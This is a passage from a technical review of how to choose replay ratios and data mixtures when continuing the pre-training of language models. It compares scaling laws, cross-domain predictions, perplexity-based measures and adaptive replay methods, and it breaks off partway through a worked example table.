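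The search that needs the least compute trains only small models and assumes that the best option for them is also best for a large one. Magnusson and colleagues tested this assumption on 25 pre-training corpora, with 1,050 models of up to a billion parameters. Ranking the corpora by the scores of models of one small size, such as 150 million parameters, picked the better of two corpora for the billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Eight ways of fitting a scaling law did no better for the same compute. Some of the corpora were mixes of two sources, but most differed from each other far more than a mix with 10% replay differs from one with 15%, so this method would probably pick the better of two replay ratios less than 80% of the time.

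Small trials can also mislead, and a scaling law fitted to them has the same weakness. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), slight changes to the learning rate can produce inconsistent findings about which data are better. The paper proposes using a very small learning rate in the trials, but only for runs that make a single pass over the data.

### When the lowest loss is not the best model

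Even a perfect forecast of the domain loss may lead to the wrong ratio. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) continued training English-centred models on about 4.7 billion tokens of Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, alone or with 20% English. They measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) and accuracy on multiple-choice tests in the new language.

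| Model and language | Perplexity, 20% replay | Perplexity, no replay | Accuracy, 20% replay | Accuracy, no replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 | 3.58 | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 | 2.79 | 42.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 | 1.82 | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 | 1.48 | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 | 2.12 | 34.3% | 32.7% |
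| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 | 3.05 | 30.8% | 26.9% |

In three of the six cases, perplexity was lower without replay, so a rule that minimises domain loss would pick 0% replay over 20%. But the model with replay scored higher on the tests in all six cases, by 3.4 to 7.3 points in those three.

The tests show the model a few worked examples before each question, and the models trained without English had become worse at learning from them. Elhady and colleagues measured this ability with puzzles that don't depend on any particular language, such as finding the largest number in a list after seeing three solved lists. Llama 2 7B scored 44.7% before the Basque training, 43.4% after Basque training that included English, and 20.1% after Basque training without English. Most of the drop happened in the first few training steps, and perplexity on Basque text did not reveal the drop.

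A limit on general loss might have caught the problem, since the lost ability came from the original training. Kotha and Liang saw a milder effect in their Basque runs, where replay improved accuracy more than it improved loss. But Elhady and colleagues compared only 0% and 20%, so their results don't show which ratio is best on the tests, or whether 5% would have been enough.

Other papers report the same mismatch. In *BLOOM+1* (2022), continued training on Russian gave lower perplexity than a less compute-intensive method that trains small add-on modules, but it gave the larger models worse scores on two language-understanding tests. In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), the mix with the lowest average perplexity for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wasn't always the best on downstream tasks. The paper attributes this to differences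 between the validation text and the tests.

*Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) supports that explanation. In models with 510 million parameters, loss on validation text from the end tasks tracked test accuracy closely across mixes, while loss on validation text from the training sources tracked it much less closely. Replay laws use the second kind of loss, because their general and domain losses are measured on held-out training text. Fitting the same formulas to losses on text that resembles the intended use could make the forecasts more useful.

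A more ambitious approach is to predict the benchmark scores themselves. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) fits benchmark accuracy as a function of several validation losses and reports low error on all 14 benchmarks tested. A single training run provides many data points for this fit, since each checkpoint has its own losses and scores. The method then uses one formula to predict the losses from the mix and this second one to predict accuracy from those losses.

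The Basque results show where such a chain could fail. Llama 2 13B reached almost the same Basque loss with and without English but scored 7 points apart, so no function of the Basque loss alone could predict both scores. A function that also took the general loss might, if it were fitted to runs with several replay ratios. Even accurate predictions of benchmark scores might not lead to the best choice of mix, because small differences between mixes are hard to see in those scores. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy across runs that differed only in their random seeds could be as high as 2 points.

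Liu and colleagues treat the link between loss and task performance in data mixing as an open question. They note that most methods find weights that perform only slightly better than weighting every domain equally, and sometimes worse.

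## Do laws fitted on small models hold for larger models and longer runs?

Que and colleagues checked two recommended ratios, both for a 1.8-billion-parameter model, a size they had also used to fit the law. At such sizes a direct search takes less compute than a fit, so a scaling law is useful mainly for models and runs that are too large to sweep. The evidence for those is mixed. Predicted losses mostly stay within a few per cent of the measured ones when the model grows by a factor of two to five. But the best mixture often changes as the model or the run grows, and the D-CPT law allows for little such change.

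### Leaving out one size

Que and colleagues held out each of their three model sizes in turn, fitted their law to the other two, and predicted the held-out size's losses. The average R² over the six domains was 0.971 for general loss and 0.952 for domain loss, compared with 0.997 and 0.980 when they fitted all three sizes. Of the five candidate forms, the D-CPT law had the highest R² on both losses. Counting effective tokens also gave a much lower R² here, at 0.68 and 0.83.

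Only one of the three tests resembles what a developer would do: predicting the 4-billion-parameter model from the two smaller ones. Even that test extrapolates by a factor of only 2.2 in model size. The other two predict the 0.5-billion model from the larger ones and the 1.8-billion model from the sizes on either side of it. The paper averages all three results, so the accuracy of the 4-billion prediction is unknown.

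Two model sizes also can't determine how loss depends on size, because they give only one difference in loss and the term A/N^α has two constants, A and α. Suppose the loss falls by 0.20 between 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. The law then predicts a further fall of 0.11 by 4 billion if α = 0.1, but only 0.04 if α = 1. Both values of α fit the two sizes exactly, so the prediction must depend partly on the starting values used to fit the constants.

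Three sizes are just enough to fix the exponent, with nothing left to check it, and it is very sensitive to small errors. In this invented example, the losses at 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters are 2.00 and 1.80, and only the measurement at 4 billion changes:

| Loss at 4B | Fitted α | Predicted loss at 14B | Predicted loss at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.688 | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.35 |
| 1.699 | 0.2 | 1.57 | 1.44 |
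| 1.709 | 0.3 | 1.60 | 1.52 |

A change of 0.01 in one measurement moves the forecast for 70 billion parameters by 0.07 to 0.09. Under the D-CPT law, this matters only to a developer who limits forgetting. In the chemistry case, where the limit allowed a rise of 0.086, a change that large in the forecast would use up most of the limit. If the law is right that model size shifts only the level of the loss, one short run at the target size would correct the forecast's level.

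A high R² is weak evidence that the law is right, which is the more important question. A better test would compare the best ratio at each model size, but Que and colleagues don't report those ratios. In the finance runs by Gu and colleagues, the tolerable share of new text rose with model size, while the shift that Wang and colleagues measured hardly depended on size.

### Checks at 7 and 14 billion parameters

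Que and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on code with 20% replay, and the predicted general loss closely followed the measured one. This extrapolates the law to a larger model, but only by a factor of 1.75, and it tests one domain, one replay ratio and one of the two losses. The loss also stays nearly flat, between about 2.57 and 2.61, so the test mostly confirms that the law predicted its overall level correctly.

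The 14-billion-parameter model appeared only in the test of how to divide a compute budget. Every run in that test used 50% replay, so the runs give no information about the effect of changing the ratio.

### Leaving out part of the run

To test the D-CPT law across run lengths, Que and colleagues divided the measurements into three segments, fitted the law to two and predicted the third. The average R² was 0.987 for general loss but only 0.913 for domain loss, the lowest of their tests. In mathematics, the D-CPT law's R² for domain loss was 0.84, compared with 0.96 for the plain sum. On general loss, the D-CPT law did better than the plain sum on average only because of medicine, where it scored 0.975 against 0.708. The plain sum was slightly better in four of the other five domains.

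The useful version of this test fits a law to the first two-thirds of each run and predicts the rest, so the predictions extend to 1.5 times the fitted length. The predicted points still come from the same runs as the fitted ones, with the same learning rate schedule. A developer planning a run of 100 billion tokens would stretch the schedule over the whole run, and no test here covers that. The test by Goffinet and colleagues, which reached 8.1 billion parameters, varied the length of the original training instead.

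### Short trials repeat scarce text too rarely

When new text is scarce, a short trial repeats it fewer times than the full run does. *Repetition Mismatch*, by Zhou and colleagues, addresses this problem. In their full run of 3.74 billion tokens, giving the Wikipedia articles a 15% share means the model passes over them 4.8 times. An ordinary trial one-sixteenth as long gives 0.3 passes, so the model never sees most of the articles. A matched trial of the same length uses only a sixteenth of the articles, which brings the number of passes back to 4.8.

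They compared the two kinds of trial on five models of 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters. Each model trained at five lengths, each about twice the one before. The table shows the share of web text that gave the lowest loss on Wikipedia text:

| Tokens in the run | 30M model, ordinary | 30M model, matched | 1.17B model, ordinary | 1.17B model, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23B | 0% | 80% | 0% | 95% |
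| 0.47B | 5% | 75% | 30% | 95% |
| 0.94B | 10% | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| 1.87B | 25% | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| 3.74B (full run) | 25% | 25% | 85% | 85% |

With ordinary trials, the best mixture for the larger model goes from 0% to 85% web text. With matched trials, it moves by only 10 percentage points. The smallest model is the exception, because its ordinary trials drift less than its matched ones.

The biomedical abstracts gave much the same pattern. The errors here are for a single trial at one-sixteenth of the full length:

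| Model | Passes in the best full run | Error, ordinary trial | Error, matched trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 22 | 30 points | 50 points |
| 124M | 11 | 65 points | 20 points |
| 345M | 6 | 75 points | 10 points |
| 757M | 6 | 65 points | 10 points |
| 1.17B | 6 | 70 points | 15 points |

Errors of 5 or 10 percentage points are close to the smallest the experiment can detect. For the largest model on Wikipedia, the losses from mixtures with 80% and 85% web text were statistically indistinguishable. Repeating some runs with different random seeds changed the loss by up to 0.0085.

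### Where matching repetition fails

One limit appears with the smallest model, which does best with more than 20 passes. The trial uses a sixteenth of the abstracts, only 7.5 million tokens, and repeating so little text that often probably causes overfitting, so the trial favours web text too strongly. With 5 million tokens of new text in total, the trial would have only about 300,000, which makes matching hardly possible.

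Matching also saves only tokens, since every trial trains a full-size model. A sweep of eight mixtures at one-sixteenth length takes half the compute of the final run. With two scarce sources, trials at one matched length didn't find the best mixture. At 757 million parameters, the predicted mixture had a loss of 2.852, against 2.770 for the best one. Adding trials at one-eighth length found the best mixture but took about three times the compute.

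The best mixture for a small model is not always the best for a larger one. On the same 3.74-billion-token run, the best mixture had 75% Wikipedia text at 30 million parameters and 15% at 1.17 billion. Some of this difference may come from the number of training tokens per parameter rather than from model size itself. The smallest model got 125 tokens per parameter, while the largest got about 3, far below the Chinchilla rule of 20. Sedova and colleagues gave two model sizes the same number of tokens per parameter, and both did best at about 20 passes. If the best number of passes depends mainly on tokens per parameter, a small model could be used to estimate it for a larger one, as long as the small model's run is scaled down too.

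These experiments don't cover forgetting, which depends on how far the model moves from where it started. A matched trial has the right number of passes but takes a sixteenth as many training steps, so it could predict the best ratio for domain loss and still be badly wrong about general loss.

### Four laws for models trained from scratch

The formulas that researchers have tested most thoroughly across sizes are for models trained from scratch on several sources. Write h_j for the share of source j, and L_i for the loss on source i. Dai and Zheng compare four earlier laws:

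- The additive law is L_i = E + 1/(Σ C_j·h_j^γ_j) + A/N^α + B/D^β. It comes from Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, and like the D-CPT law it keeps model size apart from the mixture.
- The exponential law is L_i = c + k·exp(Σ t_j·h_j), which covers one model size and one run length. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes how its users reach larger scales, by fitting separate power laws for training steps and model size.
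- *BiMix* (2024) uses L_i = (B/D^β + E) × C/h_i^γ. Only the source's own share matters, and the loss goes to infinity as that share goes to zero.
- *RegMix* (2024) treats the mixture as an ordinary regression problem, in its simplest form L_i = w₀ + Σ w_j·h_j. A straight-line formula always has its minimum at 100% of a single source, so in practice the method uses decision trees.

With two sources, the additive law behaves much like the D-CPT law's penalty for dilution. When the share of the relevant source goes to zero, the other source keeps the denominator above zero, as ε does in the D-CPT law.

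Shukor and colleagues also tried a joint law, in which A and B depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with scale. They fitted the joint and additive laws to language models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and predicted losses at 3 and 7 billion. The joint law fitted the small models better in nearly every domain. On the large models, its average error was slightly lower, 1.30% against 1.39%, but its error was higher than the additive law's in five of seven domains. The additive law's errors ranged from 0.31% on web text to 4.45% on Wikipedia.

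They then used the additive law to choose mixtures for new 7-billion-parameter models. The model trained on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on a small, high-quality dataset scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 30% for equal shares and 25% for the sources' natural proportions. Fitting the law took about four times as much compute as training one of these models, so the method saves compute only if the final run is much longer or the developer reuses the fitted constants.

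### How domains compete for capacity

Dai and Zheng build their own law on the idea that a model can hold only a limited number of skills. Domains share the common skills, such as grammar, and compete for the capacity that is left for their rare ones. If x_i is the capacity that goes to domain i, training minimises

Σ h_i·c_i·x_i^(−b_i)

with the total capacity fixed. The constants c_i and b_i describe how hard the domain is. The loss on domain i is then

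L_i = c_i·x_i^(−b_i) + A_i/(D·h_i)^a_i + E_i

where the middle term is noise that shrinks as the model sees more text from that domain.

If only the capacity term mattered, the best mixture would equal the developer's preferences at any model size. Training minimises a sum of losses weighted by the mixture, and the developer wants to minimise a sum weighted by their preferences. These sums are the same when the mixture equals the preferences. Wang and colleagues reasoned the same way for a model starting from random values. The noise term moves the best mixture away from the preferences, towards domains that are harder to learn.

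Model size does matter to a developer who wants to limit forgetting. Take two equally difficult domains with b = 0.35. At 10% old text, the formula gives the old domain about 16% of the capacity, which makes its capacity term 1.9 times what it would be with all the capacity. The extra loss is proportional to N^(−0.35), so a model ten times larger has 45% as much. With a fixed tolerance for extra loss, the developer could then train the larger model on a higher share of new text. The critical ratios of Gu and colleagues change with model size in the same direction.

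### The laws compared

Dai and Zheng fitted each law to part of a set of 64 models with a billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of 17 sources, and predicted the rest:

| Law | Average error | Constants in total |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and Zheng, capacity and noise | 1.53% | 85 |
| Dai and Zheng, capacity only | 2.06% | 51 |
| Additive | 2.21% | 595 |
| BiMix | 2.96% | 34 |
| RegMix | 6.48% | 289 |
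| Exponential | 6.99% | 323 |

By absolute error, BiMix does much worse than the exponential law, so the paper has probably swapped those two laws in one of its columns. The additive law has 35 constants per source to fit from fewer than 64 runs, which may explain why a formula with a seventh as many constants beats it. This disadvantage would largely disappear with two sources, as in most continual pre-training.

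A better test is to train a model on the mixture each law recommends. Dai and Zheng did this with models of 122, 200 and 310 million parameters, aiming for the lowest average loss over four or seven sources. Their mixture gave the lowest test perplexity each time. In another experiment, they used the 17 sources, aimed for the lowest loss on web text alone, and again beat the additive law.

To test extrapolation, they fitted their law only to models with 122 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, then predicted the best mixture for 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. A model trained on that mixture did better than one trained on the best small-scale mixture, so the law had correctly predicted which way the optimum would move. The model also matched the final loss of one trained on the additive law's mixture, even though the additive law had used many more runs, including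 some at the target scale. In a smaller extrapolation, from 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens to 700 million and 16 billion, the extrapolated mixture did better than both alternatives.

### Mixtures that move with size

Other work agrees that the best mixture moves. *AutoScale* (2024) reports that mixtures which do well at small scales can lose their advantage at larger ones. The largest test comes from *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, which concerns mid-training, a late stage in which developers switch to smaller amounts of better text. Its law is

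L = C + Σ K_i/(η_i^α_i × M^β_i)

where M is the model's size and η_i is the weight the mixture gives to a hidden component i of the data, such as factual recall. Size and mixture multiply each other in every term. The researchers fitted it to mixture-of-experts models of up to 7 billion parameters and chose mixtures for one with 55 billion, eight times as many.

| How the mixture was chosen | Weighted average benchmark score |
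|---|---|
| Capacity-aware law | 0.532 |
| Better of the additive and joint laws | 0.526 |
| Exponential law, extended to larger sizes | 0.519 |
| Best mixture for small models, unchanged | 0.514 |
| Best of many hand-designed mixtures | 0.496 |

Every formula beat copying the small models' best mixture, though the gap between the top two is small compared with the noise in benchmark scores. As the models grew, the best mixture contained more general knowledge text and less mathematics and code. The paper also compared ways to divide a fixed fitting budget among model sizes. Starting with runs at the smallest and largest sizes and then filling in the middle was the most accurate, whereas Que and colleagues spread their runs evenly over three sizes.

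### How far this applies to an existing model

*Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) argues that data mixing is not a fundamentally different problem in pre-training, mid-training and fine-tuning. Developers do face a similar choice in each, but the formulas for training from scratch assume that the model starts with no knowledge. Shukor and colleagues list continual pre-training, and text that has to be repeated, among the cases their study doesn't cover.

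The clearest mismatch is at low replay ratios. BiMix and the law by Dai and Zheng both predict an infinite general loss at 0% replay, because a model trained from scratch can't learn a domain it never sees. Continual pre-training starts from a model that has already learned the general data, and in the German sweep by Ibrahim and colleagues, general loss without replay rose only to 3.56. Shukor and colleagues kept every source above a minimum share, 10% in their example, so their runs don't cover the 5% replay that many developers use.

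Counting the original training tokens would remove the infinity, but the replayed tokens are so few by comparison that they would barely change the noise term for old text. The capacity term would then have to account for nearly all the forgetting. Under this version of the theory, the best replay ratio for a weighted sum would be lower than for a new model, because the old domain would have almost no noise left to remove.

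The capacity term also has a limit, because it describes a model that has finished dividing its capacity. Wang and colleagues found that general loss in a continued run moves towards the loss of a model trained from scratch on the new mix, so a law for training from scratch describes roughly where a very long continued run ends up. A short run stops well before that, so for a heavily trained model the law would probably overstate the forgetting.

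The interaction between model size and data mixture is the finding most likely to carry over, because limited capacity affects any model. But it is harder to measure for continual pre-training. According to *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, methods that need separate small models stop working after pre-training, because open releases usually don't include suitable ones. Que and colleagues could use three sizes of Qwen, but part of the size effect in their law may come from differences in original training tokens per parameter, as in the finance runs.

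## Does a law fitted on one domain carry over to another?

Fitting the D-CPT law takes about 25,000 GPU-hours per domain, so a version that worked on new domains would save most of that compute. Que and colleagues proposed one that predicts the level of the loss on an unseen domain fairly well. But it assumes that the replay ratio has the same effect in every domain, which other experiments contradict.

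### One extra term

The cross-domain D-CPT law is the ordinary one with a term added at the end:

L = E + A/N^α + B·r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ + F/K^μ

K is a number that describes how easy the domain is to learn, and all domains share the other constants. To get K for a new domain, the developer runs a short trial and calculates

K = w₁/k₁ + w₂·k₂

where k₁ is the loss early in the trial and k₂ is the fall in loss over the first 5,000 steps, or about 0.66 billion tokens. (The main text of the paper calls k₁ the initial loss, but the appendix measures it after 1,000 steps.) A domain with a low early loss that falls quickly gets a large K, and the formula predicts a low loss for it.

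K is fixed within a domain, so F/K^μ is a constant that adds to E and moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Going from 5% to 20% replay therefore changes the predicted loss by the same amount in the law domain as in the music domain.

K therefore affects the recommended ratio only when the developer limits forgetting, as with model size in the ordinary law. Without such a limit, the best ratio for a given amount of data is the same for every domain, and the trial is unnecessary.

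For general loss, a constant shift between domains can't be right. At 100% replay the run contains no new text, so the general loss must be the same whatever the new domain, and a constant shift would have to be zero at every ratio. The domains differ most when there is no replay, and the difference shrinks as replay increases. In the sweeps by Ibrahim and colleagues, with no replay, the general loss was 1.12 higher after German training than after SlimPajama training. The gap was 0.34 with 5% replay and 0.08 with 50%. The German run was shorter, but that can't explain a gap that shrinks this much. The law by Wang and colleagues allows for the difference, with a steeper shift for more distant domains.

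### Predicting two domains from four

Que and colleagues tested their law by fitting it to four of their six domains and predicting the other two, for all 15 possible splits. They compared four ways of calculating K. The table gives the R² on domain loss:

| What K uses | All six domains fitted | Two domains held out |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss | 0.946 | 0.586 |
| Early fall in loss | 0.853 | 0.587 |
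| Both | 0.992 | 0.861 |
| Both, plus the change in the rate of fall | 0.993 | 0.676 |

They chose the third version. The fourth fits slightly better when the fitting data covers every domain and much worse when it doesn't, a typical sign of overfitting. The chosen version may overfit too. Its shift depends on E, F, μ, w₁ and w₂, but one is redundant, because multiplying both weights by a number has the same effect as changing F. That leaves four adjustable numbers to match the levels of four domains.

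The held-out R² is 0.861, compared with an average of 0.980 for laws fitted within a single domain, and the Huber loss rises from 0.0157 to 0.5335. These Huber losses appear to be sums over every measurement. If so, the typical error grows from about 0.3% to about 5%. A 5% error on the chemistry loss of 1.73 is 0.09, which is much larger than the 0.01 change in that loss when replay went from 0% to 10%.

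Much of that error probably shifts the whole curve and so cancels when two ratios are compared, but the scores don't show how much cancels. Que and colleagues also didn't use the cross-domain law to recommend a ratio for an unseen domain and check it against real runs.

The held-out R² for general loss is much higher, at 0.989, but this is an easier test because the general validation text is the same in every split and the runs at 100% replay don't depend on the domain. All four versions of K give an R² between 0.985 and 0.989, so the choice of K hardly matters for general loss.

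A fit that includes all six domains has a higher R² on domain loss than the separate fits do, 0.992 against 0.980, even though its errors are several times larger. This is because pooling domains with very different losses, such as music at about 0.75 and chemistry at about 1.73, adds a lot of variation that a simple shift can explain.

The paper estimates that a new domain takes about 1% of the usual compute, or roughly 250 GPU-hours. That estimate excludes fitting the law to the other four domains first, which takes about 100,000 GPU-hours. The resulting constants apply only to the Qwen-1.5 models and Dolma text used to fit them. Each trial runs for 5,000 steps, or 2.5% of a full run, so the 1% figure must assume trials for only some of the 27 combinations of model size and ratio.

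### The Chinese medical text

Que and colleagues single out medicine, the only domain in Chinese, as a poor fit. Their ordinary law, fitted to medicine alone, has a Huber loss of 0.0092 on general loss, twice that of the next worst domain. On domain loss, medicine has the lowest R² of the six domains (0.958) but also the lowest Huber loss (0.0076). The formula therefore predicts the medical loss closely, and R² is low because that loss varies little. The formula is bad at predicting how Chinese medical text affects the loss on general text.

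That could be because of the language, subject or style of the data, and one data set isn't enough to separate their effects. The published cross-domain scores are averages over all 15 splits, so they don't show how well the law did when medicine was one of the held-out domains.

### Finance and academic papers

Gu and colleagues found that the critical replay ratio depends on the domain. For their smallest model, it was 63.3% for academic papers (36.7% new data) and 70.2% for finance (29.8% new data). This 6.9-point difference is larger than the 5.1-point change they found when they doubled the model's size.

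The proposed explanation is that academic papers are closer to the old data than finance text is. Papers made up about 10% of the general pre-training text and finance made up less, so the model had to adapt less to papers and forgot less. This agrees with the German and English sweeps, where the more distant text needed more replay.

The general loss may also peak earlier because of what the general validation text contains, even if the model forgets just as much about everything other than papers. If that text has the same make-up as the pre-training text, about a tenth of it is academic papers. Training on papers lowers the loss on that tenth, which offsets some of the rise on the rest.

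Two domains at one model size can't establish a rule. Any difference between papers and finance, such as how repetitive the text is, would explain the two numbers equally well. Gu and colleagues estimated each domain's share of the old data but didn't otherwise measure its distance from that data. They list the small number of domains as a limitation. The comparison also depends on where very flat loss curves peak, so part of the gap could be noise.

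### Laws for transfer

Researchers tried to measure closeness between kinds of text before anyone fitted a replay law. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much Python code a model's earlier training was worth. They trained some models on Python from scratch and fine-tuned others that had already learned from ordinary text. They then calculated how many extra characters of Python the first kind would need to match the second, and fitted

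D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_T is the number of extra characters, D_F the amount of Python used in fine-tuning and N the number of parameters. They read α as a measure of distance, with a smaller value for closer text. It was 0.18 for models pre-trained on text and 0.096 for models pre-trained on half text and half code in other languages.

With these constants, pre-training that included code was worth 11 times as much Python as pre-training on text alone when there was almost no Python to fine-tune on, and 3.5 times as much when there were a million characters of it. Similarity between the old and new data therefore matters most when new data are scarce. But Python was the only target tested, and the law describes only how old training helps with new text, so it cannot predict forgetting.

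Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, borrowed a formula from work on images and fitted it to five kinds of text:

L = (A·p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pre-training and f the amount of fine-tuning data. G is the transfer gap, the part of the loss that no amount of pre-training would remove and only fine-tuning data can. Barnett fine-tuned 15 saved versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, taken from different points in its pre-training, on small amounts of each data set:

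| Fine-tuning text | Transfer gap G | Irreducible loss E | Exponent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.54 | 0.123 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 | 0.126 |
| Enron emails | 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.159 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 2.68 | 0.228 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 | 0.059 |

The emails and the cat genome have almost the same gap, although the emails were in the model's pre-training data and the genome isn't language. Barnett's explanation is that the genome has little structure to learn, as its high irreducible loss suggests, so a pre-trained model has little left to learn from it. A small gap can therefore mean that the new data is close to the pre-training data or that it is nearly random.

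The early loss in K has the same problem, since a high value could mean either unfamiliar or unpredictable text. The early fall in loss helps to distinguish them, because the loss on nearly random text stays high. That may be why K worked best with both measures. Barnett's β, which sets how quickly extra data lower the loss, also varies almost fourfold between data sets. The cross-domain law can't represent this variation because it uses one exponent for all domains.

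### Perplexity as a measure of closeness

A model's perplexity on new text shows how unfamiliar the text is before any training. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law*, use it to choose which new text to train on. They measure the base model's perplexity on medical papers from PubMed and draw many random subsets that differ in the average perplexity μ and its spread σ. After training on these subsets, they fit

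L = E + D_c / (μ^(α₀ + α₁σ) × σ^(β₀ + β₁μ) × D^α_D)

The law lets the exponents on μ and σ depend on each other because a simpler version with fixed exponents fit many of the measured losses poorly. The lowest loss came from text of moderate perplexity with a moderate spread. Very easy text teaches the model little, and very hard text is often noise. A greedy search then adds one chunk of text at a time to bring the selection's μ and σ close to the best values.

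The law predicted the losses on a held-out 10% of the subsets well for models of 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score on ten medical tests was 69.3 before training, 71.3 after training on randomly chosen text and 72.5 after training on the selected text. Two of the ten tests account for about four-fifths of the gain over randomly chosen text. On one of them, the score rose from 57.89% to 63.16%, which is what one more correct answer out of 19 would give.

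The law hasn't been tested on a second domain, because the held-out subsets came from the same PubMed collection as the fitted ones. It also has no term for the replay ratio, so it can't be used to choose one. Scores on three general tests stayed within 0.3 points of the starting average whichever text the model trained on, so these runs show little about forgetting.

### Starting perplexity and new languages

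There is better evidence for perplexity as a guide to replay in the experiments of Elhady and colleagues, who compared 0% and 20% English when adapting models to other languages. They observed that English helped more when the base model was weaker in the language. Their results, ordered by starting perplexity, show how closely the two are related:

| Model and language | Perplexity before training | Gain in accuracy from 20% English |
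|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 23.64 | 5.3 points |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 13.66 | 7.3 points |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 6.27 | 3.9 points |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 4.36 | 1.7 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 2.28 | 3.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 2.18 | 0.9 points |

Perplexities from different model families aren't strictly comparable because each family tokenises text differently, but the order also holds among the three Llama 2 7B rows, which share a tokeniser. A developer could measure the starting perplexity in minutes. The table shows where replay is worth more, but it covers only two ratios, so a formula for the ratio would need a full sweep of ratios in each language.

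*ATLAS* measures closeness between languages more directly, by training models on an even mix of two languages and counting the tokens they need to reach the loss of a model trained on only one of the two. If the mixed model needs twice as many, the second language neither helped nor hurt. The paper measures 80 pairs this way and estimates the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other measurements. Languages that shared a script or a language family helped each other more, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages.

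These measurements improved predictions for language mixtures that the fit had not included. The R² was 0.82 when the law gave separate weights to the languages that most often appeared alongside the target, and 0.66 when it treated all other languages alike. The cross-domain D-CPT law, by contrast, gives each domain only a shift. Because the models learned their languages from scratch, the weights measure how much text in other languages helps the target language, but not how much a model forgets.

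### Replay and the learning rate in Sailor

Developers of multilingual models have mostly used similar replay ratios. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), one recent family of South-East Asian models continued training on 200 billion tokens, 25% of them English, and another on 500 billion tokens, 20% of them English. The first mix also included 20% code, so its replay ratio is 45% if the code counts as old data.

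Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Sailor*, fitted a rule instead. They adapted Qwen1.5 models to languages such as Thai, Malay and Vietnamese, and first ran trials on small models, including one with 120 million parameters that had learned mostly English. Each trial used a different learning rate and language mix. For a fixed number of tokens, English loss followed a quadratic curve in

log(English share) − log(learning rate)

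and Malay loss followed one in log(Malay share) + log(learning rate). So English loss depends on the English share divided by the learning rate. A run with 20% English at a rate of 10⁻⁴ should end with the same English loss as one with 10% English at half that rate.

The model learns different amounts of Malay in the two runs. If the rest of the mix is Malay, the Malay share times the learning rate is 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ in the first run and 0.45 × 10⁻⁴ in the second. For a given English loss, this product is largest at 50% English with a correspondingly high learning rate. But Dou and colleagues found little further gain in the new languages above 10⁻⁴, so they used that as their peak rate. That rate and the limit on English loss determine the English share.

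Dou and colleagues use the rule to explain why Lemur, a code model built from Llama 2, kept its ability in ordinary language with only about 9% ordinary text. Its learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁵, and by the rule it would have needed about 23% at 10⁻⁴. The chemistry runs by Que and colleagues used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, so their recommended 7.6% would correspond to about 25% at 10⁻⁴. This last conversion is rough because Dou and colleagues fitted the rule to languages, but it suggests that some of the disagreement between published ratios comes from the learning rate and not the domain.

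The rule is undefined at 0% English, where the logarithm is infinite. English loss also kept rising as the trials went from 0.25 to 2.25 billion tokens. The final models trained on 200 to 400 billion tokens, so an English share that looks safe in a short trial may not be safe for the full run.

Dou and colleagues chose each language's share of the mix by training small models on 64 random mixtures for about 1,000 steps each. They fitted a linear regression to the product of the losses in all the languages, used it to score a million simulated mixtures and picked the best. If the regression uses the languages' shares without transforming them, it always favours a single language, like the linear form of *RegMix*, so the result depends heavily on which mixtures are simulated.

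## Can the mixture be adjusted during training instead of predicted?

A predicted ratio stays fixed during a run, even though forgetting changes as training goes on. Several recent methods therefore measure the model during the run and use the result to choose what it trains on next. Thede and Chen's Replay on Demand goes furthest because it has no preset ratio.

### How old and new text compete

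A passage can have a high loss because the model hasn't learned it, or because nobody could predict it. Thede and Chen separate the two by subtracting the loss of a reference model, which leaves the reducible loss. For old text, the reference is the original model, so the difference measures how much the model has forgotten. For new text, it is a specialist trained on the new text alone, so the difference measures how much the model still has to learn. The procedure is:

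1. Train the specialist without replay until its domain loss stops falling, which takes about two passes over the new text, and then for another half pass at a falling learning rate.
2. Run the specialist over all the new text and the original model over all the old text, and store the loss of every passage.
3. At each step of the real run, draw 2,048 passages, about half of them old, and compute the current model's loss on each.
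4. Subtract the stored losses to get the scores.
5. Rank old and new passages together and train on the top 1,024.

Invented figures show how a replay ratio comes out of this. Suppose the pool has four passages and the batch has room for two:

| Passage | Reference loss | Loss early in the run | Score | Loss late in the run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New: court ruling | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
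| New: statute | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
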